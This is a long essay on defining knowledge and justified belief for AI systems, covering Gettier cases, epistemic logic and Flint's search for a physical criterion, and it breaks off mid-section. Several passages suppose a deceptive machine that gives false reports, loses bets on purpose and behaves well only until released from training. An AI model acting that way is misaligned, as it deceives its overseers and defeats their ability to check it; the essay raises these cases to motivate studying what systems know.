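# Defining knowledge and justified belief for artificial agents

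## The question and the classical definition of knowledge

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds of belief. One of its central questions is what knowing something requires beyond being right about it. The discussion mostly concerns propositional knowledge, such as Susan's knowledge that Alyssa is a musician, rather than familiarity with a person or place, such as knowing Alyssa or knowing Vancouver. Philosophers have asked the question mainly about people. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, now ask it about machines because they need to say what a system knows, what it believes and whether its beliefs deserve trust.

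*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) illustrates the question with a robot vacuum cleaner. Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, wanted to be able to tell whether his vacuum cleaner had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. If it unexpectedly had, he might switch it off. Finding videos of people on it would trouble him less, even if they contained all the data a patient analyst would need to work out that psychology. He is concerned about information in a form the machine could act on, whether or not it ever does.

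One reader of Flint's post proposed that an agent knows a fact if it reports the fact when asked, or would bet on it at long odds. Flint agreed that this is a good measure when it is available. But a deceptive machine could give false reports, and could even lose money on purpose, so that people take it for a simple device until it is ready to turn on them. Flint therefore wanted a definition that an investigator could apply to the machine's internals without relying on its inputs and outputs, though he granted that this might be impossible. Most of the definitions he tried identify knowledge with a physical match between a machine and its surroundings, and all of them have counterexamples.

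Rohin Shah, who summarised Flint's posts for a newsletter on alignment research, distinguished two easily confused tasks. The first is to build an agent that will form good beliefs. Under the rules of probability theory, such an agent assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. The second task is to determine what an existing system knows, and these rules help much less with that. People know many things without being ideal probabilistic reasoners. A neural network is produced by automatically adjusting a vast number of numerical weights, so no engineer chose where in it to store the belief that stairs are dangerous. An investigator who examines the network needs a criterion of knowledge that applies to things nobody designed to satisfy it, and philosophers' definitions are the obvious place to look for one.

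### Situations, propositions, credences and policies

Most of these definitions share a small vocabulary. Suppose two questions about a flat are unsettled, whether anyone is at home and whether the balcony door is open. There are then four possible situations. (Philosophers call situations that settle every question "possible worlds".) A proposition is what a "that" clause expresses. It is true or false in each situation, and for many formal purposes we can treat it as the set of situations in which it is true. "Someone is at home" is then a set of two situations. One proposition entails another when the second is true in every situation where the first is.

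To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Most definitions of knowledge use outright belief, which *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes as closer to having settled a question than to being fairly confident of the answer. A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gives credence 0.5 to someone being home with the door open, 0.3 to someone being home with the door shut, and 0.1 to each of the two situations in which the flat is empty. Its credence that someone is home is the sum of the first two, 0.8. Whether 0.8 is enough for outright belief is a separate question.

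A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each possible environment, such as "clean if the flat is empty, otherwise stay in the dock". It covers environments that never occur, so watching the agent may not reveal the whole policy. For example, in a flat that is always empty, a vacuum cleaner with this policy behaves the same as one that cleans every day.

### Justified true belief

The definition from which nearly all modern discussion starts has three conditions. A subject S knows that P if and only if

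1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) found versions of the classical definition, that knowledge is justified true belief, in the work of his contemporaries Roderick Chisholm, who wrote of "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer, who wrote of "the right to be sure". He thought Plato had considered something like it too. Its standing as the traditional view is partly a legend, since the twentieth-century critics who attacked it also stated it most clearly.

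The truth condition makes knowledge factive, meaning that one can only know what is true, whereas a belief can be false. As Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief*, people once believed that the earth was flat, but they did not know it, because it was not flat. People do sometimes say they "knew" something that was false, as when spectators say, just after the home team has won, that they "knew" it would lose. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that "knows" is not factive, but most epistemologists hear it as exaggeration. The truth condition does not require that anyone could check whether the belief is true. If a tossed coin lands heads and rolls down a drain, it is still true that it landed heads.

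The belief condition has attracted more serious doubts. In Colin Radford's example, Albert takes a quiz on English history and answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets this and most of his other supposed guesses right because he once learned the dates and has retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that his uncertainty keeps him from knowing. The same puzzle arises for a machine that answers correctly while rating its own confidence low. An investigator who looks only for confident commitment will miss any knowledge or tacit belief of the kind attributed to Albert.

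The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William decides for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but not knowledge. A person can be justified without having produced an argument. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they could not defend that belief. Someone who has good reasons for a belief must also base the belief on them. In the Stanford entry's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Some say it is a reason the believer can access, while reliabilists say it is the quality of the process that produced the belief.

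### Gettier's case, and one for a machine

Gettier's argument relies on two assumptions that most philosophers accept. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason, then the person is justified in believing Q.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the second assumption his belief is justified. But it is true because of his own coins, which he knows nothing about. Gettier took it as clear that Smith does not know his conclusion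 is true, and almost all epistemologists have agreed.

The same kind of case can arise for a machine. Suppose a hospital runs an assistant, based on a language model, that searches the hospital's documents before it answers. A visitor asks which floor the head of cardiology works on. The assistant retrieves the staff directory, which lists Dr Pires as head of cardiology, and a room plan that puts Dr Pires on the third floor. It answers that the head of cardiology works on the third floor. The directory has almost always been right, and the answer follows from the two documents. But the directory is out of date. Dr Wynne took over the department on Monday and happens to work on the third floor too.

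Whether a language model has beliefs is a separate dispute. If the assistant does have them, its answer is a true belief with good support, but it is right by luck. An accuracy test would mark the answer correct and could not distinguish it from one taken from an up-to-date directory.

Philosophers now use the name "Gettier case" for any justified belief that is true by luck in this way, including some much older examples. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find real water there under a rock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* identifies two features that these cases share. The justification leaves room for error, and some odd circumstance then makes the belief true anyway. The classical definition was supposed to explain what separates such cases from ordinary ones. Without that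 explanation, nobody can say where the definition stops being right, even if it seems nearly right because such circumstances are rare in everyday life.

### Four repairs

The most direct repair adds that the belief must not rest on any false premise. Smith's belief rested on the false premise that Jones would get the job, and the assistant's belief also rested on a false premise. The condition fails because some Gettier cases involve little or no reasoning. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog in the field. What he sees is a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, but a real dog lies a few feet away, out of his view. His belief is true and comes from ordinary perception, with no false premise, yet he does not seem to know that there is a dog in the field. The condition is also harder to apply to a trained network, because somebody would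 have to say which of its internal steps count as premises. With the hospital assistant, one can at least point to the retrieved pages.

In 1967 Alvin Goldman developed a second idea, that the fact itself must cause the belief. The simplest causal theory drops justification and requires only a true belief caused by the fact. It gives the right result for Smith, because the coins in his own pocket did not cause his belief, and for James, because the hidden dog did not affect what he saw. Goldman also published the best-known case against the theory, in 1976, and owed it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. Unaware of this, he happens to look at the one real barn in the county and believes that he sees a barn. The barn causes his belief through good eyesight in daylight, but he would have been wrong if he had looked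 at one of the façades instead. Most philosophers say he does not know that he sees a barn, though this verdict is less firm than the one on Smith. Ernest Sosa, who defines knowledge as belief that is true through the believer's skill, accepts that Henry knows there is a barn in front of him but holds that he lacks a further, more reflective kind of knowledge.

Henry's problem seems to lie in what would have happened in other situations, and two further repairs address this. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that if P were false, S would not believe P. On a common reading of this conditional, S does not believe P in the nearest possible situations where P is false. The travellers fail the test because, without the water under the rock, they would still have seen the mirage and believed there was water. The hospital assistant also fails, because the old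 directory would have led to the same answer even if Dr Wynne had been in a room on the second floor.

Saul Kripke found a case in which the sensitivity condition gives an awkward result. All the façades in Henry's county are green and real barns are red, but Henry does not know that colour distinguishes them. He looks at the one real barn and believes that there is a red barn there. That belief is sensitive, because a façade in its place would have been green and he would not have taken it for a red barn. His belief that there is a barn there is not sensitive, because the green façade would have fooled him. Only the first belief meets the condition, even though it entails the second and Henry was equally lucky in both.

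Most epistemologists gave up on sensitivity for a different reason, which Keith DeRose set out in 1995. George can see and use his hands, and he would notice if he had lost them, so he can know that he has hands. But if he were the handless victim of a demon that feeds him false experiences, he would still believe he was not. By the sensitivity condition, then, George knows that he has hands but does not know that he is not a handless victim of a demon, and it is hard to accept both claims together. The condition also cannot be tested on truths of mathematics, because they are true in every possible situation, and so there is no situation where they are false in which to ask what S would believe. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this among the reasons philosophers looked for an alternative.

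They found the safety condition, which Sosa proposed in 1999 and which reverses the conditional. S's belief that P is safe if P is true in all nearby situations in which S believes it, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. George's belief that no demon deceives him is safe as long as there are no demons in nearby situations, regardless of what he would believe if there were. The assistant's belief is unsafe because a slightly different allocation of offices would have made it false.

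Juan Comesaña's counterexample is a belief that seems to be knowledge but is unsafe. The host of a Halloween party does not want a man named Michael to find it. Judy stands at a junction and gives every guest the same, correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move to another house. One guest very nearly came in a lifelike Michael costume but chose another at the last moment. He gets the directions from Judy and seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can answer that the situation in which he wears the costume is not near enough to count, but must then explain what makes a situation near. Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge requires safety, has conceded that one may have to decide whether a belief is knowledge before one can decide whether it is safe. This is not a problem for him, because he does not want to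 define knowledge, but it makes safety hard to use as a test. Anyone who tested the hospital assistant by altering its documents would have the same difficulty. A change of department head is surely a nearby possibility and a forged directory perhaps is not, but the safety condition does not specify how to decide which possibilities are near.

### A recipe for counterexamples

By the 1990s, philosophers had spent three decades repairing the definition of knowledge and finding new counterexamples. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, offered an explanation of why this kept happening. She gave a procedure for producing a Gettier case against any definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition (justification, repaired or not) that is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it.

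The extra condition, J, does not guarantee truth, so there is a possible situation in which S believes P and J is satisfied, but P is false. The falsehood must be a matter of bad luck. If some describable feature of the situation were responsible, its absence could be added to J, and repeating this would eventually produce a J that guaranteed truth, contrary to the assumption. A second accident could then make P true without affecting anything J depends on. Every condition of the definition would hold, but S would not know P, because S would be right only through good luck cancelling bad luck.

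Zagzebski tried the procedure on a medical example designed to survive the earlier repairs. Dr Jones believes that her patient Smith has virus X. He has all the symptoms, they fit no other known virus, and a blood test shows very high antibody levels. All her evidence is true, and nothing she could readily discover counts against the diagnosis. In the first step, the diagnosis is wrong, because an unknown virus is causing the symptoms and an oddity of Smith's biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. In the second step, Smith has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to have caused any symptoms or raised his antibody levels. Dr Jones's belief is now true, but her evidence is unchanged and has nothing to do with the infection that makes it true.

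The same procedure works on the hospital assistant. Suppose the hospital improves it until 999 answers in 1,000 are correct, and every answer that meets this standard counts as justified. One answer in 1,000 is still wrong. We can take one of those wrong answers and imagine the offices rearranged so that it is true. The answer is then justified and true, but it still isn't knowledge. Better engineering makes such cases rarer, but they remain possible as long as some wrong answers meet the standard.

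The second step requires that whether P is true can change while J stays the same, and some of the repairs rule this out. If the fact that P must cause the belief, then P must be true. Safety also requires P to be true, because the actual situation is one of the nearby ones, and so does sensitivity, because someone who actually believes a falsehood already fails the test. Zagzebski's argument therefore defeats the ban on false premises and any reliability condition short of perfection, but it does not apply to the causal and modal conditions. Those conditions fail in particular cases, those of Henry and the barns or the guest at the party, but a series of counterexamples is weaker evidence than a proof that no condition of a given form can work.

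Zagzebski saw three ways to respond. The first is to make justification so strict that no false belief can be justified. Truth then no longer needs its own condition, and even a doctor as careful as Dr Jones turns out to have been unjustified. Few philosophers have wanted this, though it has defenders. The second is to make justification and truth nearly independent and accept Gettier cases as knowledge, on the ground that knowledge is mostly luck anyway. The third is to keep the close but imperfect connection between justification and truth and add a condition that the belief not be true by luck. The third sounds the most sensible, but it needs an account of which kinds of luck rule out knowledge. Somebody who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it was lucky to get the book, but she still knows what she learned.

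### Knowledge first, or true belief alone

Williamson drew the more radical conclusion from this history that perhaps knowledge has no definition in terms of belief plus other ingredients, and the search for one was a mistake. Few interesting concepts have such definitions, and explanation has to start somewhere. *On Putting Knowledge ‘First’* (Ichikawa and Jenkins, 2015) describes the resulting programme as treating knowledge as basic and using it to explain belief and justification, which reverses the older tradition's order of explanation. For instance, believing something might be treating it as one treats the things one knows.

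On this view, knowing is a state of mind in its own right. In *A State of Mind*, Williamson groups it with love, pain, hope and belief, and characterises it as the most general factive mental state. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing. He also identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows. The view is compatible with knowledge requiring truth, belief and justification, but it denies that knowledge can be built out of them. There is no short argument for the position, and its supporters defend it by pointing to how well epistemology goes once one adopts it.

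Williamson's account is of mixed use to someone investigating a trained system. It gives conditions that anything known must meet, but no procedure for finding out whether a given state meets them. And if knowing is a factive state, nobody can establish it from the system's internals alone. Suppose two internally identical robot vacuum cleaners have maps that place the kitchen door on the left, but a builder moved the door in one of their flats this morning. At most one of the machines knows where the door is. Flint's hope of identifying knowledge from the internals therefore needs to be amended, at least to include checking the world they represent. Any definition with a truth condition has this consequence, including the classical one, but it is more surprising in a theory that treats knowing as a mental state.

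Crispin Sartwell proposed in two papers, published in 1991 and 1992, that knowledge is simply true belief. Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, reconstructs his case in order to answer it. In one of Sartwell's examples, a mathematician sees the solution to a problem in a flash of insight, without a proof. In another, a mother continues to believe, correctly, that her son is innocent while the evidence against him mounts. Sartwell held that both of them know. He claimed only that the examples leave both sides with an equal burden of proof, and he added a dilemma. If justification is valuable because it leads to truth, it is a means to knowledge and a test for it, and a means to something is not part of that thing. If justification is valuable for its own sake, inquiry has two goals that can conflict, and a concept that combines them is incoherent.

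Aikin replies that the mathematician has years of training behind the flash of insight, so justification is present even if the proof is not. He compares the mother to a gambler who bets his house on the number three because he loves the number, and wins. The casino may let him say that he knew it, because correcting him would be tiresome and only the result affects the payout, but his wife would want a fuller explanation. Aikin answers the point about conflicting goals with the example of a good sport, who must both play well and play by the rules. Those goals can conflict, yet the idea of a good sport is coherent. On the other half of the dilemma, Aikin concedes the point to Sartwell for anyone who explains justification purely as a tendency to produce truth, and he leaves the defence to philosophers who hold that view. Le Morvan (2002) attempted such a defence in *Is mere true belief knowledge?*,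 and Hofmann defended Sartwell in reply in *Epistemic means and ends*, so that part of the argument is still open.

Aikin, adapting an argument from William Lycan, raises a further objection to Sartwell's definition of knowledge as true belief, and it applies to any system that has to report its own state of mind. People who believe something also believe, if they stop to think, that it is true. Anyone who accepts the definition must therefore regard every belief he is aware of having as knowledge, and can't distinguish "I believe" from "I know" in his own case. An assistant that applied the definition to itself could never tell a user that it believed the office was on the third floor but did not know.

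Sartwell's proposal does better when the question is about somebody else. Suppose friends are planning a surprise party for Eugene and one of them asks whether he knows about it. If Eugene believes there will be a party, the answer is yes, and his friends don't care whether he has good grounds. Some philosophers accept a second, lightweight sense of "know" for such cases. The owner of the vacuum cleaner is in a similar position to Eugene's friends, because a machine that had arrived at an accurate model of his fears by accident could exploit it as well as one that had learned it properly, as long as the model stayed accurate. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have the concept of knowledge in order to pick out informants they can rely on. The hospital staff need such an informant, since those who read the assistant's answer about the third floor will return with other questions.

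## Knowledge as truth in every situation the agent cannot tell apart

An informant is reliable in the strictest sense if it could not be wrong while in its present state. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, uses this condition as a complete definition of knowledge, with no separate requirement of belief or justification. The formal work goes back at least to Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quote Hintikka as holding that a person's knowledge divides all possible scenarios into those compatible with it and those incompatible with it.

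Computer scientists later applied the idea to networks of machines, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) set out the theory in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. An agent's local state is everything stored inside it at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory and the current value of its sensor. A global state is a complete description of the situation, consisting of the local state of every agent together with the state of their surroundings. The definition is then:

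An agent knows P in a global state s if and only if P is true in every possible global state in which the agent has the same local state as in s.

Global states in which the agent has the same local state are indistinguishable to it. This means only that the agent's information is not enough to determine which one is actual. The agent need not be trying to distinguish them, or be capable of trying.

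### What a thermometer knows

For example, a digital thermometer might show whole degrees Celsius and be accurate to within one degree. Its local state is the reading. A global state is a pair, the room temperature and the reading, and the possible global states are all the pairs in which the two differ by at most one degree. The reading is 20 and the room is at 20.6 degrees. In the possible states with a reading of 20, the temperature ranges from 19 to 21.

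| Proposition | True? | Known? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature is between 19 and 21 | Yes | Yes | It holds in every possible state with a reading of 20 |
| The room is above freezing | Yes | Yes | Every temperature from 19 to 21 is above freezing |
| The reading is 20 | Yes | Yes | The reading is the agent's own local state |
| The reading is within one degree of the temperature | Yes | Yes | It holds in every possible state, whatever the reading |
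| The temperature is above 20 | Yes | No | The reading would also be possible at 19.4 degrees |
| The temperature is below 20 | No | No | It is false |

A thermometer that stores its past readings has a richer local state and may know more. Suppose the room cannot warm or cool by more than one degree an hour, and an hour ago the reading was 22. The room was then at 21 degrees or more, so it is now at 20 or more, and the thermometer knows that the temperature is between 20 and 21. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses both ways of describing an agent. If the agent's local state includes its complete history, it never forgets what it once knew. If the local state includes only what the agent holds at present, two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the agent can no longer tell which occurred.

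### The axioms of knowledge and of belief

K P means "the agent knows that P". Fagin and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the following principles hold for any agent and any set of possible states.

1. Closure under known implication: if K P and K (if P then Q), then K Q. Both P and "if P then Q" are true in every state the agent cannot tell from the actual one, so Q is true in all of them too.
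2. Generalisation: if P is true in every possible state, then K P. The states the agent cannot tell apart are some of the possible states, so P is true in those as well.
3. Factivity: if K P, then P. The actual state is one of the states the agent cannot tell from the actual one.
4. Positive introspection: if K P, then K K P. The agent has the same local state in all the states it cannot tell apart, so if it knows P in one of them, it knows P in all of them.
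5. Negative introspection: if not K P, then K (not K P). For the same reason, if the agent fails to know P in one of these states, it fails to know P in all of them.

When the thermometer reads 20, for instance, it knows that it does not know whether the temperature is above 20, because it lacks that knowledge in every situation where it reads 20.

Logicians call this system S5. Its most disputed principle as a description of people is negative introspection. Someone who has been misled may wrongly think he knows something, and then he does not know that he fails to know it. *Epistemic logic* (2009), a chapter in a textbook on modal logic, points out that Hintikka's logic of knowledge was the weaker system S4, which lacks negative introspection. S4 replaces "has the same local state" with a relation that need not run in both directions. The first two principles still hold after any such change,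 because they depend only on knowledge being truth throughout some set of situations.

This definition makes knowledge factive and gives the expected verdict on Gettier cases. Smith would have had the same evidence if his own pockets had been empty, so he does not know his conclusion. The hospital assistant does not know its answer, for the same reason. Zagzebski's recipe does not apply, because no false proposition can meet this standard. Whether the assistant would know the answer on an ordinary day, with an up-to-date directory, depends on whether outdated directories count as possible.

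For belief, the usual axioms are those of a weaker system called KD45, which Halpern and Pucella describe in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. It replaces the states the agent cannot tell apart with the states the agent treats as possible, which need not include the actual state. Factivity therefore fails. For example, if a sensor jams at 20 while the room heats up to 30 degrees, an agent that treats the sensor as sound falsely believes that the temperature is at most 21. KD45 replaces factivity with a consistency axiom, which says that the agent does not believe a contradiction. This holds because the agent treats at least one state as possible and no contradiction is true in any state. Closure, generalisation and both kinds of introspection remain. Local states alone do not determine which states an agent treats as possible, so an account of belief needs some further fact about how the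 agent uses its information. Logicians have proofs about whether one can then define knowledge in terms of belief, which are discussed later.

### Proofs about coordination

The definition applies to anything that has states, so an investigator does not need to find sentences written inside a machine or ask the machine for its reasons. Fagin and colleagues count even wires and message buffers as agents. Engineers already talk this way. They may say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses noticed that designers relied on such reasoning informally but left it out of their proofs. The definition makes the reasoning exact: the sender knows that the packet has arrived because it has arrived in every possible run of the system in which the sender has received the acknowledgement.

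Their best-known application is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the message arrives. But A does not know that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B does not know that it did. Each message delivered adds one more level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, but no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate their attack.

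The proof has two parts. Halpern and Moses first show that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, meaning that both generals know that both are attacking, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose that both attack, and consider any state that A cannot tell from the actual one. A's local state is the same there, and A follows fixed rules, so A attacks there too. A correct plan never lets one general attack alone, so B also attacks in that state. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument so does B. This holds whenever they attack, and they attack in every state that A cannot tell from the actual one. B therefore knows in all of those states that both are attacking, so A knows that B knows. Repeating the argument gives every further level.

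The second part shows that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. The sender of the last message to arrive has the same local state whether or not it gets through, and common knowledge in a group changes only if every member's local state changes. The last message therefore does not affect what is common knowledge. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first, so anything that is common knowledge after the messages would have been common knowledge without them. The generals would not attack if no message had arrived, so under any correct plan they never attack.

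This is strong evidence that the definition is useful. The result covers every plan the generals could adopt, because the proof makes no assumption about how they store or process information. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits the paper with starting a line of research on variants of common knowledge suited to coordinating actions, and economists have also taken up the problem. Such proofs rely on the definition counting an agent as knowing everything that its information settles. If an agent lacks the knowledge it needs even by this standard, no amount of computing power will help it. For the same reason, the definition is a poor guide to what an agent will actually manage to do.

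### Knowing everything that follows

Under this definition, an agent knows all logical truths and everything that follows from what it knows, however long the derivation. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, 8,633 is 89 times 97. Arithmetic is the same in every possible state, so by the principle of generalisation every agent knows this, including the thermometer. The same is true of the product of two prime numbers of 300 digits each. Widely used encryption depends on the fact that nobody has a practical way to recover the two primes from such a product, but under the definition every agent already knows what they are.

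The gap between what an agent's information determines and what the agent works out also appears in language models. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles about ten people who each have some status, such as mud on the forehead, that they cannot see for themselves. Someone announces that at least a certain number of the ten have it, and in each round that follows, everyone says whether they know their own status. The model plays one of the ten and has to work out its status from the rules and a record of the earlier rounds, which together determine the answer. Most of the models did well in the standard version, in which each person sees the other nine, even when the researchers replaced the muddy children with gymnasts or singers. When each person saw only a random selection of the others, accuracy fell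 sharply for every model. By the definition, a model with the whole record in its local state knows the answer in both versions. Newer models may do better, but nobody could have predicted the drop in accuracy from what these models knew in this sense.

One reply is to accept the consequence but rename this kind of knowledge. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* uses "implicit knowledge" for what an agent's observations settle and "explicit knowledge" only for what the agent can derive. Saying that the thermometer has implicit knowledge of the factors of 8,633 is harmless, since nobody expects it to state them. But an account of explicit knowledge is still needed, and Halpern and Pucella compare several.

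In the awareness approach, an agent knows P only if it is also aware of P, and the modeller lists the propositions of which it is aware. This suits an agent that lacks a concept, as the thermometer lacks the concept of a factor. It works less well for Halpern and Pucella's example of Alice, who understands what it would be for a certain large number to be prime but cannot tell whether it is. A modeller can remove "this number is prime" from her list, but this represents her ignorance without explaining it. It is more natural to say that Alice considers two situations, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is not, although one of them is mathematically impossible. Some logicians do admit such "impossible worlds", but it is hard to say which ones an agent entertains. Halpern and Pucella note that even in Alice's simple case there is little guidance on how to generate them.

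On the algorithmic approach, an agent knows P if a procedure it uses returns "yes" when queried about P. A procedure that tries every divisor up to 100 returns "yes" to the claim that 8,633 has a factor other than itself and 1. It returns "don't know" to the same claim about the product of two 300-digit primes. Since a procedure can be wrong, one must also require it to be sound, meaning that it returns "yes" only if P is true in every state the agent cannot tell from the actual one. This approach has been useful in the study of security, where the agent is an adversary who intercepts messages and can decrypt only those for which it has the key. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* uses ordinary knowledge for what the participants take to be possible in an exchange of messages, and algorithmic knowledge for the limits of the adversary's computing power. To model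 a stronger adversary, an analyst can give it a procedure that tries to factor large numbers.

These replies make the definition somewhat less appealing. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, in their least restricted forms, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds can each represent any finite list of sentences as what an agent knows, so none of the axioms of knowledge holds in general. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail, and that a response by the logician Max Cresswell, once repaired, becomes a theory on which knowing something means standing in a relation to a sentence. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticised such theories. An investigator who chose the original definition because it needs no inner sentences would then have to look for sentences after all, or for a procedure that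 answers queries. With a language model, the obvious procedure is to ask it, but Flint's deceptive machine would give false answers and use a different procedure for its own purposes.

### The knowledge of a thermostat

If the thermometer is connected to a heater that is on exactly when the reading is below 20, the resulting thermostat has two states of its own, on and off. When it is on, the reading is 19 or lower, so by this definition the thermostat knows that the room is at 20 degrees or lower. Halpern and Moses point out that even a processor with only one state, which cannot tell any situations apart, knows every proposition that is true throughout the system. Many people take such results as a sign that the definition does not capture knowledge, since a thermostat seems to have no beliefs, let alone knowledge.

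The usual reply is that ascribing knowledge to a system is a tool for the person who designs or analyses it and implies nothing about an inner life. Halpern and Moses do not claim that their account is the only correct one, and they suggest that for some purposes one might say that a processor knows only what is explicitly in its database. One can add that the thermostat knows very little, because it divides all the possible conditions of the room into two groups, whereas the thermometer divides them into dozens. This is a fair answer if the objection is that "knowledge" is too grand a word for such a modest fact.

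This definition does not help with Flint's vacuum cleaner. A machine that holds videos of its owner has those videos in its local state. If some fact about the owner's fears is true in every possible situation in which the machine holds those videos, then the machine knows that fact, just as well as a machine that had extracted the fact and could use it. The definition therefore misses the difference that mattered to Flint. The algorithmic approach can distinguish the two machines if somebody can identify the procedure each one uses. Another remedy is to ask whether the machine can make its actions depend on the fact, which leads to a different definition of knowledge.

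### Which states are possible

The table of what the thermometer knows relies on its reading always being within one degree of the true temperature, but real sensors fail. Suppose this one can jam at any reading while the room is at any temperature from −10 to 40 degrees. A reading of 20 is then compatible with that whole range, so the thermometer knows only that the temperature is between −10 and 40, which it would know without a sensor. The thermometer may never have jammed, and nothing has changed except the modeller's list of possible states.

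A list can also be too short. If the sensor has jammed at 20 in a room at 30 degrees, a modeller who left jams off the list will conclude that the thermometer knows something false, namely that the temperature is at most 21. Factivity is guaranteed only if the actual state is on the list. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge such assumptions in their examples. A man walking through San Francisco in sunshine knows it is sunny there, but only if the modeller excludes the possibility that he is hallucinating in the rain. The safety condition had the same weakness.

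Engineers reply that they can state their assumptions and defend them. If two of the thermometers are in the room, at most one has jammed, and they read 20 and 21, then the temperature is either between 19 and 21 or between 20 and 22. A device connected to both therefore knows that the temperature is between 19 and 22. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at most one has jammed, which anyone can check against the record of failures. Halpern and Moses likewise derive the set of possible runs from the rules that the processors follow and from explicit assumptions about the communication lines between them. Once that set is fixed, what an agent knows depends only on its local state, so an investigator could determine it by examining the machine's internals, as Flint hoped. But choosing the set still requires checking the world. If builders sometimes move doors, the set must include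 runs in which they do, and then neither of the two identical vacuum cleaners knows where the kitchen door is, even though one has a correct map.

Nobody supplies such a set of possible situations for a trained network. In the puzzles that Gabay and colleagues used, the rules determine every possible situation, and a short program can find the right answer by eliminating situations one at a time. The hospital assistant has no such rules. If any page might turn up in its search whatever the state of the hospital, its documents rule out no situations, and it knows only what could not have been otherwise. If the only possible situations are those in which the documents are accurate, it knows everything they imply. A sensible set lies between these extremes, and choosing it requires facts about how the hospital maintains its directory, which no one could learn by examining the network.

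An investigator might instead take a set of test questions as the possible situations. The result then depends heavily on what counts as the local state. A network's internal state while it processes a question consists of very many values, so 1,000 different questions will probably produce 1,000 different states. Each state then occurs in just one situation on the list, so by the definition the assistant knows every fact about that situation, including who was on holiday that day. To avoid this, the investigator has to treat some coarser feature of the internal values as the local state. A thermometer's designer can say which part carries the reading, but no one can identify the network's feature in this way because nobody designed it.

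Much of what a language model can answer without documents depends on its weights, which do not change between questions. Whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France therefore depends on whether training could have produced the same weights if the capital were elsewhere. It very probably could not, because a great many texts would have been different. If a true claim appears only on one carelessly written web page, that page might well have read the same had the claim been false. In that case the model does not know that the claim is true, even if it repeats the page accurately.

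## Knowledge as a physical match with the world

To apply the definition from epistemic logic to a network, an investigator first has to decide what the network's local state is and which situations are possible. Flint (2021) hoped for a definition that works on matter directly. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, he asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. One of his examples is a shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about. Somebody points to a corner and claims that knowledge is accumulating there, and the investigator has to test the claim without knowing where the computers are or what codes they use.

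Flint wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge that anything with goal-directed influence over the future would have to meet. The conditions could not take "agent" or "computer" as basic terms, but they did not have to provide a practical way to detect knowledge. He feared deception that could begin during training. A system that behaves well only so that its overseers will release it must first have learned something about its training. He also suspected that knowledge distinguishes agents from other things that reach a target despite disturbances. A ball rolling downhill and a team building a house both do this, but only the team accumulates knowledge along the way.

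### Resemblance

If an inspector boards an old sailing ship and finds drawings of the nearby coast, there is evidently some knowledge on board. This suggests that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. Flint makes "resemble" exact by pairing each point on a map with a point in the world and comparing a value at each, such as the shade of the paper and the brightness of the ground. The map resembles the world if one value helps to predict the other. The same method works for figurines on a table in a military planning room, whose positions one can compare with those of cities or people.

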